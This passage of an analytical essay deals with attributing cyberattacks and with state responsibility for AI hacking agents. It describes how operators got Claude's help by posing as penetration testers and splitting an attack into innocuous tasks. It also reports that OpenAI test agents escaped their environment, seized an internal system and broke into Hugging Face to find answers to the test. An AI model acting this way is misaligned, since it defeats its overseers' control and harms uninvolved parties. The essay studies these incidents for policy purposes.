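Klein also said he had evidence he could not disclose. It may well be the most convincing evidence, but outsiders have to take it on trust, just as they do when a government accuses someone on the basis of secret intelligence.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model, which was probably monitored, when they could have used a private one. She told CyberScoop that they must have wanted someone to notice, perhaps as a message to Washington. But an impostor who wanted China to be blamed would also have chosen a company that was likely to notice and publish. Or the hackers may simply have thought Claude was the best tool. Russian-speaking spies, who do not seem to have wanted publicity, were using it a few months later.

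### Evidence that outsiders could not check

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. He thought the report contained nothing to act on. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology companies, research laboratories and others that had agreements with it, but did not want to publish them.

In SC Media's *Anthropic’s AI disclosure*, Mike Bell, founder of the security company Suzu Labs, pointed out that Anthropic had expressed high confidence in the Chinese connection without explaining its method, and that no government or victim had publicly supported the claim. He was writing less than a day after the announcement, so the lack of public support did not mean much yet.

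Anthropic's accusation falls short of Eichensehr's standard for public evidence. Sharing indicators privately with security companies helps, because they can compare the indicators with their own records and object if they don't match. But outsiders, including diplomats, would not know whether any company had made that comparison.

Publishing the indicators might have helped a victim confirm that the same people had attacked it, or helped a rival company test the overlap with known Chinese groups, but it would not have shown who paid the hackers either.

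In MITRE's public ATT&CK catalogue, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* attributes the operation more cautiously, to a "likely China nexus espionage actor". "Likely" leaves some room for doubt about China, and "nexus" is vaguer than state sponsorship and could cover an officer, a contractor or a freelance spy who hoped to sell the results. MITRE relied on Anthropic's account for the details, so its entry is not a second, independent source.

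Anthropic has since become more open. Its September 2026 threat report included indicators of compromise (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*). According to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, the report also included snippets of malicious code and of the hackers' instructions.

### What a usage record can show

A victim's network shows what an intruder did there. An AI company's records can also show what the intruder asked for.

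In the GTG-1002 campaign, people chose the targets, decided when to move from reconnaissance to intrusion, authorised the use of stolen passwords and settled which data to take. An investigator at one of the victims might have seen the passwords in use and the files leaving, but could only have guessed at the decisions behind them. Anthropic's records also covered failed attacks. A company that kept the hackers out may never have known it was a target, but Anthropic could see the whole list of about 30, which is much better evidence of what the hackers wanted than any one intrusion.

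Intent matters most when an intruder has not yet done damage. In the hypothetical attack on the German power company, investigators found a program that could cut off the electricity, but could not tell whether anyone planned to use it. If the attackers had paid for a hosted model, its records might contain an order to prepare a blackout, or an order to map the network that the AI agent then exceeded. Germany would presumably respond very differently in the two cases.

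Analysts can also use records to compare attackers. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. If a banned hacker opens another account and works in the same way, an analyst with these records might notice. The victims of the two accounts would probably have no reason to share information with each other.

Operators sometimes lie to the model, though. GTG-1002's operators got Claude's help partly by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences. They also gave it small tasks that each looked harmless, while their own framework kept track of the overall attack. Anthropic therefore had to reconstruct the plan from fragments, and some of the instructions it read may have come from the framework rather than a person. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only how the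 operators used Claude.

A usage record shows what the hackers told the model, but the instructions that matter in law are those a state gave the hackers. Investigators would benefit greatly if an operator typed that a ministry needed the files by Friday, but few operators are likely to do so.

### When the record is missing or misleading

An attacker can avoid leaving a useful record by using a stolen account. In one of the criminal cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), thieves used an organisation's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack others. The customer details on the account would have pointed to the victim of the theft, though the content of the requests might still have identified the thieves.

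Resellers cause a similar problem. If a firm buys access to a model and resells it to hundreds of customers, the AI company may see one large account in which a spy's requests are mixed with everyone else's. The AI company then depends on the reseller to know who its customers are and to be willing to identify them. The reseller may be in a country whose government has no interest in helping.

Open-weight models may be the biggest limit on evidence from usage records, because no company has a record of their use and the attackers who most want to stay hidden have the best reason to accept a somewhat weaker model. Usage records will tend to identify attackers who are careless, in a hurry or in need of the most capable models. These have included at least one group that looked like Russian intelligence, so the records are still useful.

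If the people who broke into Canada's export system had used a model hosted in the suspected state, Canadian investigators could ask the company hosting it for the records, but the company's government would have a say in what they received.

AI companies also have an interest in how they report attacks. A campaign in which Claude did most of the work of a skilled team was embarrassing for Anthropic, but it also advertised what Claude could do. The company ended its report by urging security teams to try AI for defence, which it sells. Companies also choose which cases to publish and how to describe them, and Anthropic promises on its *Threat Intelligence* page to share findings with governments and the public only "when relevant". None of this suggests that Anthropic invented the Chinese connection.

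The opposite risk is that companies stop publishing. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, worried that press coverage would dwell on Claude's role in the attacks and overlook that Anthropic had uncovered them. Martin quotes him as writing that if nobody encourages or requires companies to share such findings, "they'll stop". A duty to report serious misuse, like the one Britain has proposed for the Manchester Compact, would make it harder for companies to publish only the cases that suit them.

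### WhisperGate and two Russian military units

Anthropic's investigators used Claude to sort through the large amount of data that GTG-1002 left behind. Language models are well suited to this kind of work. Identifying the attacker is harder, and researchers have tested language models on that task using a real case in which human analysts disagreed.

On 13 January 2022, a month before Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers attacked Ukrainian government bodies with destructive malware called WhisperGate. They also defaced government websites with messages in Ukrainian, Russian and Polish, pretending to be Polish. Security companies came to agree that the GRU was behind the attack, but not on which unit. CrowdStrike saw a resemblance to NotPetya, the work of Sandworm (the GRU's Unit 74455). The Slovak company ESET also attributed the attack to Sandworm, with varying confidence. Microsoft tracked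 the hackers as a separate group, which others call Ember Bear. In September 2024 American prosecutors charged five officers of another GRU unit, 29155, better known for assassinations and sabotage.

In *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate*, Adamov and Carlsson (2025) tested whether software could identify who was behind WhisperGate, taking Ember Bear and Unit 29155 as the correct answer. They trained eight standard classifiers (programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new ones) on the indicators and techniques of ten hacking groups, then gave each classifier the evidence from WhisperGate. Separately, they gave the evidence to ChatGPT-4o and asked for the five most likely culprits, with percentages.

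| Method | Sandworm (Unit 74455) | Ember Bear (Unit 29155) |
|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 94% | 0% |
| Neural network | 92% | 0% |
| Linear SVM | 90% | 0% |
| RBF SVM | 69% | 6% |
| Random forest | 39% | 31% |
| Decision tree | 31% | 37% |
| Nearest neighbours | 22% | 35% |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 0% | 92% |
| ChatGPT-4o, evidence only | 80% | Not in its top five |
| ChatGPT-4o, after reading reports on Ember Bear | 75% | 85% |

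Five of the eight classifiers rated the wrong unit as more likely, most of them by a wide margin. Only one rated the right unit as clearly more likely. An investigator who did not already know the answer would have had no good reason to trust that classifier over the other seven.

The percentages are also less meaningful than they look. The classifiers' figures are all multiples of 1/49, so they seem to be shares of 49 separate clues rather than probabilities that a group was guilty. The five percentages in ChatGPT's first answer add up to 330%, although the groups were competing suspects in the same attack. ChatGPT also treated Sandworm and APT28 as one group in that answer, but they are different units of the GRU.

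ChatGPT changed its answer only after Adamov and Carlsson added intelligence reports about Ember Bear to the conversation, and then ranked Ember Bear first, at 85 per cent. It apparently took the reports as a hint about the answer, since its new answer began by noting "the additional information that the data is associated with Ember Bear". The reports might have supplied a missing link, though, because Ember Bear was known to use SaintBot, a malicious program that was among the clues.

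Adamov and Carlsson did not run the obvious check of repeating the experiment with reports on a group that was not responsible, such as APT29, to see whether ChatGPT would name that group instead. They conclude that AI with suitable extra information can solve the attribution problem, but their results fit just as well with a model that tends to name whichever group it has just been given reports on. If an official gives the model a file on a country they already suspect, it might name that country because of the file and attach a percentage to the answer.

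The design of the classifiers' test also largely predetermined the finding that Russia was responsible. Adamov and Carlsson described all ten groups in the training data as Russian state-sponsored, so the classifiers could not have attributed the attack to Poland or to a new attacker. The evidence consisted of indicators and techniques, so the test hardly measured whether software could recognize the Polish messages as deceptive.

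Confusing the two units would make little difference to state responsibility, because both belong to the GRU, but it would matter to a prosecutor charging particular officers or a government deciding whose assets to freeze.

### How well models do on many cases

*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2) on 350 real reports about 86 groups. The reports averaged about 3,000 words, much longer than the sentences and paragraphs used in most earlier tests.

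Mezzi and colleagues had the models extract the name of the group that each report was about. The models were right 87 to 89 per cent of the time, which is not very impressive when the answer is in the text. Long reports often mention several groups, and the models sometimes picked the wrong one. When given a group's name and description and asked for its country, the models were right 70 to 78 per cent of the time.

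Giving the models worked examples or further training often lowered their scores. With worked examples, Mistral's score for countries fell from 78 to 64 per cent. After further training on the task, GPT-4o's score for extracting a group's name fell from 87 to 68 per cent.

Mezzi and colleagues also measured how far GPT-4o's confidence differed from its accuracy. A model that is 90 per cent confident but right only 70 per cent of the time has a gap of 20 points. GPT-4o's average gap for countries was 19 points, and giving it worked examples doubled the gap to 38. The measure does not show whether a model is too confident or not confident enough, but the researchers describe the models as overconfident. This is a serious fault in a model used to advise on accusations, because a government that wants to be 90 per cent sure needs to know how often the model is right when its stated confidence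 is 90 per cent.

The models were less erratic than the title suggests. When the researchers asked the same questions ten times, the largest uncertainty in any average score was about six percentage points.

In the part of the study closest to state responsibility, models had to identify each group's type, such as a criminal gang or a state hacking unit. Some models scored only 2 per cent. Random guessing among a few types would have done much better, so the models may have used different terms from the researchers' labels. For example, "nation-state actor" and "spy" were separate labels, but a GRU unit is both.

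In other tests, too, models named the country more accurately than the group. In *AURA* (2025), GPT-4o's first guess at the group was right 63 per cent of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first guess at the country was right 83 per cent of the time. When allowed two guesses, Claude always included the right country. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a few countries account for most of the known groups, and a model that confuses two Russian groups still gets Russia right. The test may also have been small, since the scores are consistent with only 30 cases.

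Specialised training can greatly raise a model's scores on attribution tests. In *CyLens* (2025), ChatGPT-4o identified the attacker 40 per cent of the time, and a small model trained for security work did so 84 per cent of the time. But one of the "threat actors" the models had to name was Mirai, a network of hijacked devices. *CyLens* faults an OpenAI model for answering "outside attacker" instead. "Mirai" would have been a more precise answer, but a diplomat would still not have known whom to accuse.

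In *AthenaBench*, Alam, Bhusal and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing real attribution. They took 100 published reports, had GPT-5 rewrite them as lists of behaviour without the groups' names, and checked by hand for phrases that gave the answer away. They found the leading models of 2025 "subpar" at naming the group. Even this test may have been too easy, because the lists could still include the names of rare malware. One list mentioned TOUGHPROGRESS, a program belonging to APT41, so a model that had read about it could name the group from memory.

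A model's score can also depend on how researchers mark its answers. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) examined eight security tests with ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some markers accept "Fancy Bear" when the expected answer is "APT28", another name for the same group, while others require an exact match. Such choices changed scores for naming attackers by up to 70 percentage points. Two tests of the same skill also ranked the ten models in quite different orders.

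All these tests treat the attributions in published reports as correct. In 2017, a model would have received full marks for attributing the tools Neuron and Nautilus to Turla, although they were Iranian. A model that learns from such reports will repeat their mistakes. It will also be easily fooled by an AI agent that has learned to imitate a threat group from the same reports. None of the published scores measures how often this imitation would fool a model.

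### Reading the malware

In *LCC-LLM*, Pedraza Pohlenz, Hadi and colleagues (2026) set out to use language models for "malware attribution", by which they mostly mean working out what a malicious program does and which malware family it belongs to. They collected about 34,000 Windows programs, most of them malicious, converted them into forms that a model can read, and trained models to analyse them.

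A trained model was tested on 43 types of task and scored on how close its answers were in meaning to reference answers. The average score was 0.634, where 1 is a perfect match. On naming the malware family, the model scored 0.655 but never gave the right name, repeatedly answering "classification" instead. When it listed the attack techniques in a program, about half of those it named were correct, and it found only 36 per cent of the ones it should have.

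The researchers also ran their full system, which checks the model's answers against other security tools and databases, on ten real malware samples. All ten analyses passed, but to pass, the system only had to produce a structured analysis, not identify an attacker. Such an analysis could still save a human analyst hours of work.

Even correctly identifying the malware family would often leave the attacker unknown. For example, anyone can download AsyncRAT, the largest family of remote-control programs in the dataset. The study's task did not include naming the state behind an attack.

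### From the account to the ministry

AI companies' records are most useful for linking the machine to the person who used it. If George, the man at the keyboard in Lin's story, had paid for a hosted model, the company might have the address he connected from, his payment details and everything he asked the model to do. Investigators with a court order could then look for him without tracing the attack through Karen's computer in Arkansas. The records could also link his attack to others from the same account, which would help analysts assign it to a threat group. They would not include what Ivan of the FSB said over dinner, so investigators would need other evidence of the Russian state's role.

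AI tools give analysts modest help early in an investigation. They can extract server addresses from malware, summarise long reports and suggest similar earlier intrusions for a person to check. This speeds up the search for the machines and threat group behind an attack. It does not identify the individual attacker, and a model's guess at the attacker's country would not show that a government had directed them.

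A record's legal value depends on George's relationship to the state. If he is an intelligence officer on duty, identifying him is enough to attribute the attack to his state. If he is a contractor, the victim also needs evidence that he acted on the state's orders, which is more likely to come from an intercepted call or an informant than from an AI company.

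## Who is responsible when an AI agent acts on its own

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, though nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and the agents got out of the test environment and went looking for the answers to the test on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's admission made clear who had run the agents, but it was less clear what the company was responsible for, since it had not ordered the attack. The same problem would arise in international law if a government's AI agent did something similar in another country.

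### How OpenAI found out

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that AI agents had carried out an intrusion from beginning to end and reached some of its internal datasets and credentials. The company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and data, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. According to OpenAI, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

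Hugging Face had unusually complete evidence. It had recorded more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, and it used AI to reconstruct the intrusion in hours, which would normally have taken days. But it didn't know who was running the agents or which model they used. It thought the model might be a hosted model that somebody had tricked into breaking its rules, or an open-weight model that had no rules. In both cases, it assumed that an attacker had sent the agents.

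Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, later said the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the attack was so sophisticated. The suspicion was correct, but sophistication alone would have been a weak basis for an accusation.

On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate strange behaviour during a test. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion, and had found the same account in its own investigation. On 21 July OpenAI publicly accepted that its models were responsible for the intrusion (OpenAI, 2026).

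OpenAI did not discover that its own agents had carried out the intrusion until a week after it ended. OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection by comparing records, which OpenAI was willing to do. A military unit that recognised its agent's work might have kept quiet, and Hugging Face might still be looking for the attacker.

### What California alleges

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI as a "public nuisance". He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

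In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He does not accuse anyone at OpenAI of ordering the attack. He says the company ignored or missed warning signs in the preceding weeks and admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

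OpenAI's own timeline supports part of this. After an alert on 27 June, staff found agents misusing an internal system, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. A second alert on 5 July showed that agents had taken control of the system. OpenAI took it offline, made changes and resumed the tests on 7 July. The events that led to the intrusion began on 8 July.

Bonta and OpenAI seem to disagree about how OpenAI learned that it had lost control of its agents. Bonta says OpenAI claims to have realised this only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI reports that its own alert started the investigation and that it then contacted Hugging Face. The difference matters because a company that catches its own runaway agents is at least supervising them, even if badly.

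OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be a fair complaint about California's choice of defendant, but it doesn't help OpenAI argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

### An agent that exceeds a military unit's orders

Suppose a military unit tells an AI agent to copy files from a rival navy's network without damaging anything or entering any other network. The agent searches for passwords, gets into a hospital network in a third country and disables the patient records. The hospital, which nobody in the unit had heard of, has to cancel operations for a week.

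The unit is a state organ, so under article 7 its conduct counts as the state's even if the unit "exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions" (CCDCOE, *Scenario 05*). Without that rule, a state could avoid responsibility by including an instruction not to cause harm in every order.

The state is responsible for what the AI agent did because its unit launched the agent, and launching it was an official act. A lawyer for the state could object that article 7 covers organs, people and entities, and that an AI agent is none of these, but the victim does not need to show that article 7 covers the agent itself. The state would be responsible in the same way if the unit had launched a missile that went off course and hit the hospital.

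Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, cites article 7 to argue that AI leaves no legal vacuum. He says a state that deploys an AI system takes responsibility for its "reasonably foreseeable consequences". But article 7 does not mention foreseeability, so a state is responsible for an on-duty officer's actions even if nobody could have predicted that he would disobey orders. Foreseeability of the damage may matter later, when the victim has to show that the state broke a rule.

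### The same agent in a contractor's hands

If a private contractor runs the agent, the hospital's government has a much harder case. It needs evidence of the state's instructions, direction or effective control, according to CCDCOE's *State responsibility*. Article 7 helps only if the contractor's own country has given him official powers by law.

The ministry that hired the contractor told him to copy naval files. The victim could argue that breaking into the hospital was incidental to this task, since the agent was looking for passwords to use against the navy. It is harder to argue that disabling the patient records was incidental. The victim would also struggle to prove that the ministry had effective control of the operation, because nobody was controlling it at the time.

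The victim state's case for holding another government responsible would be stronger if that government's officials could watch the agent and stop it. A ministry that wants to avoid responsibility therefore has a reason to hire someone else to run the agent and to ask for no means of stopping it, even though anyone worried about harm to hospitals would want officials to have that control.

A company may also be working for no government. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent working on a health research task accessed non-public data on the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Hall, in *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*, says the incident happened during an internal test and appears to be the first of its kind.

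Australia knows that the agent was OpenAI's, but that does not give it a claim against the United States for the intrusion. OpenAI is not a state organ, and a test it ran for its own purposes is not an act of the American government. Australia could argue that the United States failed in its duty of due diligence, but it would probably have to show that American officials knew what the agent was doing. Suing OpenAI under national law, as California has done, looks more promising.

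### Harm that nobody intended

In the military case, the hospital's government can attribute the agent's conduct to a state, but it still has to show that the state broke a rule. Some rules may require intent. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, examines whether this is true of article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which forbids states to use force against one another. He distinguishes three kinds of intent that the article might require:

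- Specific intent means that the state meant to use force against the target it hit.
- Hostile intent means that it meant to use force against the country it hit, even if it hit the wrong target there.
- General intent means that it meant to use force against somebody.

Buchan himself thinks article 2(4) requires no intent. The four readings give different answers for the hospital, assuming that the damage was serious enough to count as force:

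| What article 2(4) requires | The unit meant only to copy the navy's files | The unit meant to wreck the navy's network |
|---|---|---|
| Specific intent | No breach | No breach |
| Hostile intent | No breach | No breach |
| General intent | No breach | Breach |
| No intent | Breach | Breach |

Few scholars have considered the question, and most of them favour requiring hostile intent. On that view, the hospital's government has no claim under article 2(4) in either case.

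The main precedent is the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, during NATO's intervention in Yugoslavia. The pilots were using an outdated map. China called the bombing a blatant transgression of international law "whether deliberate or not", but did not specifically invoke the ban on force. Scholars who think the ban covers only acts with hostile intent cite this omission as support, because the United States had meant to attack Yugoslavia rather than China. Buchan replies that China spoke of an attack, and that Russia and Iraq said the bombing had violated the UN Charter.

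The Belgrade bombing does not settle the case of the unit that meant only to copy files. The United States intended to bomb something, so China could have been right even if article 2(4) requires general intent. The debate also came right after the bombing, when angry governments were probably not choosing their legal terms very carefully.

The hospital's government could instead complain that the unit violated the country's sovereignty. That complaint would probably be stronger than one based on the ban on intervening in another state's affairs, because it would depend more on the damage than on what the unit wanted. The ban covers only coercion, and the unit was not trying to make the government do anything.

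### Carelessness as a ground of responsibility

Bonta's argument against OpenAI has an equivalent in international law. Marques argues that if a state deploys an AI hacking tool without adequate testing, safeguards or supervision, the law should treat harm from the tool's predictable behaviour as a foreseeable effect of deploying it. He points out that Stuxnet spread beyond the machines it was meant for, so states have known about this kind of risk for years.

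He would apply the same reasoning when a third party tampers with the agent. If someone corrupts the data it learns from, the state that deployed it should normally still be responsible for the damage, because security experts know this can happen. Only very sophisticated or unprecedented tampering might break the link between the state's conduct and the harm.

Marques is partly describing what the law ought to be. International law has no general rule against carelessness. Whether carelessness is enough to breach an obligation depends on the obligation, and the embassy bombing in Belgrade leaves that unclear for the use of force. Buchan thinks some governments may have regarded the bombing as negligent, because the CIA had revised its map twice since the embassy moved and had not corrected the location.

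Foreseeability should now be easier to prove. A military unit that lost control of an agent in 2020 could have said that nobody had seen such a thing before. After the summer of 2026, a unit that leaves an agent unsupervised over a weekend will find that hard to say. The excuse might be even less believable if the unit's own records contain alerts like those OpenAI received on 27 June and 5 July.

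Poor supervision can also matter when a contractor runs the agent. If officials did nothing after learning that the agent had strayed into the hospital's systems, the victim could accuse the state of failing to exercise due diligence. The victim would have to prove what the officials knew, but not that they had ordered anything.

### Whether an AI agent is only a tool

In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities*, Haataja argues that AI hacking systems are best seen as tools people use to achieve effects. On this view, lawyers should ask what an operation did to the other country, much as they would with any other weapon. Haataja also holds that those who launch such operations generally know the likely effects in advance.

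The opposing view is that autonomy creates gaps in responsibility, because the operator did not intend the harm, could not control the agent at the time, and may be unable to explain why it acted as it did. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) describes a similar division among scholars and practitioners at a November 2025 workshop. Some thought AI changed the scale of cyber operations but not their nature, so existing law was generally sufficient. Others said AI was developing too quickly and unpredictably for anyone to be sure of that.

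The view that an AI agent is a tool is convincing when a state's own forces run the agent. Under this view, nobody has to decide whether software can disobey an order, and the state can't blame the software.

The argument that the agent is a tool is less convincing when a rule requires the state to have intended harm. It then makes matters worse for the victim, because only the intentions of the people who used the agent count, and they meant to copy some files. States could fix this by accepting Buchan's reading of article 2(4), but they have not clearly done so.

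The gap in control also exists when a contractor runs the agent. The legal test is whether the state directed or controlled the contractor's operation, and his use of an AI agent does not settle that. If the agent itself selected a hospital as a target, the victim may be unable to find an order for that attack because nobody gave one.

The tool view is mostly right about causation. The hospital's computers would have kept working if the unit had not launched the agent, and lawyers can argue about whether the harm was foreseeable, as they do with other dangerous equipment. But Haataja's assumption that operators generally know the effects in advance is questionable. Participants at the Lieber Institute workshop warned that available tests often cannot show how reliable AI systems are. Even OpenAI did not expect the models it had built to attack Hugging Face.

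### Accident as an excuse

A state caught damaging a hospital might say that its agent had malfunctioned. That defense would not undo attribution, but it could defeat a claim that depends on intent.

The state might also plead force majeure, which under the International Law Commission's articles excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to meet its obligations. A state cannot rely on this plea if it helped cause the situation or accepted the risk of it, and a state that sent an agent into other people's networks would have trouble showing that it had done neither. Even if the plea succeeded, the articles leave open whether the state would have to pay for the damage.

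A state could attack a hospital deliberately and then blame the software. To use this excuse, however, it has to admit that the agent was its own, which is usually the hardest fact for the victim to prove. A state that nobody has identified would do better to stay silent, so the excuse is mainly useful to one that has already been caught. It also becomes less believable each time a state uses it, especially if the supposed accidents keep harming the same rival.

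### When an accident looks like an attack

A victim could also mistake a real accident for an attack. An agent that strays into a hospital's network uses the same methods as one sent there deliberately, so the hospital's records may look the same in both cases.

Hugging Face could wait while it investigated, but a government whose hospitals had failed during a dispute with a neighbour might feel that it could not. The neighbour might deny responsibility in good faith because it had not yet checked what its own agents were doing. If the neighbour took a week to find out, as OpenAI did, the victim might already have retaliated.

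Automated defences would leave even less time. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* treats their use in self-defence or countermeasures as highly problematic because they apparently cannot identify the objective and subjective elements of a hostile operation, which include the intent behind it. If an intrusion was an accident, a system that automatically hits back could start a conflict, whereas one that only blocks the intruder would do little harm.

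An early warning from the operator would help the victim judge whether an intrusion by an AI agent was an accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 such intrusions are accidents. Before anyone accuses them, states report half of their accidents, but also falsely report one in 20 of their deliberate attacks as accidents. The victims would then receive 10 true reports and 4 false ones, so an early report would raise the probability of an accident from 20 to 71 per cent. The new US–China channel for AI incidents would be a natural place to give such a warning, if both sides agreed that it covered military agents.

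### Evidence of an accident

Delangue said on the day of OpenAI's announcement that he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The two companies were already working together, and OpenAI had little reason to rob Hugging Face. A rival military would have to offer much more than its word:

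| Evidence | Who holds it | What would suggest an accident | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | The operator, and any company that hosts the model | They ruled out the target or the damage | The operator may have expected the agent to ignore them |
| The agent's actions | The victim, and usually the operator | They served the assigned task, and the damage helped nobody | An attacker can make damage look pointless |
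| The time of the confession | Both sides | It came before any accusation | A guilty state may expect to be caught |
| The operator's response | Both sides | It stopped its agents and helped with repairs | A guilty state can do this once it has what it wanted |
| Earlier alerts | The operator | The agent had strayed before without benefiting anyone | They also show that the operator had been warned |

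The agent's instructions would probably be the most useful evidence, but a unit that knows its agents often ignore limits could forbid an agent to touch hospitals and still launch it near one, hoping it would attack. Investigators would also need to see how the agent had behaved in earlier tests and what the unit's officers had said about the results.

OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike to check its main findings, and two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to review how the models had behaved. Few military units would let outsiders read an agent's instructions, because they would reveal whom the unit was spying on. A state might show the instructions privately to a third government that both sides trusted, or release only the part about the hospital, though the victim would then wonder what the rest said.

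If an agent had already entered other networks by mistake, its latest intrusion is more likely to have been a mistake too, but the operator should have stopped using it. OpenAI's record of the two alerts before the intrusion makes its account of an accident more believable, but also helps California argue that the company should have foreseen the attack. A state with similar records would have to either disclose them and look careless or withhold them and look as if it had intended the attack.
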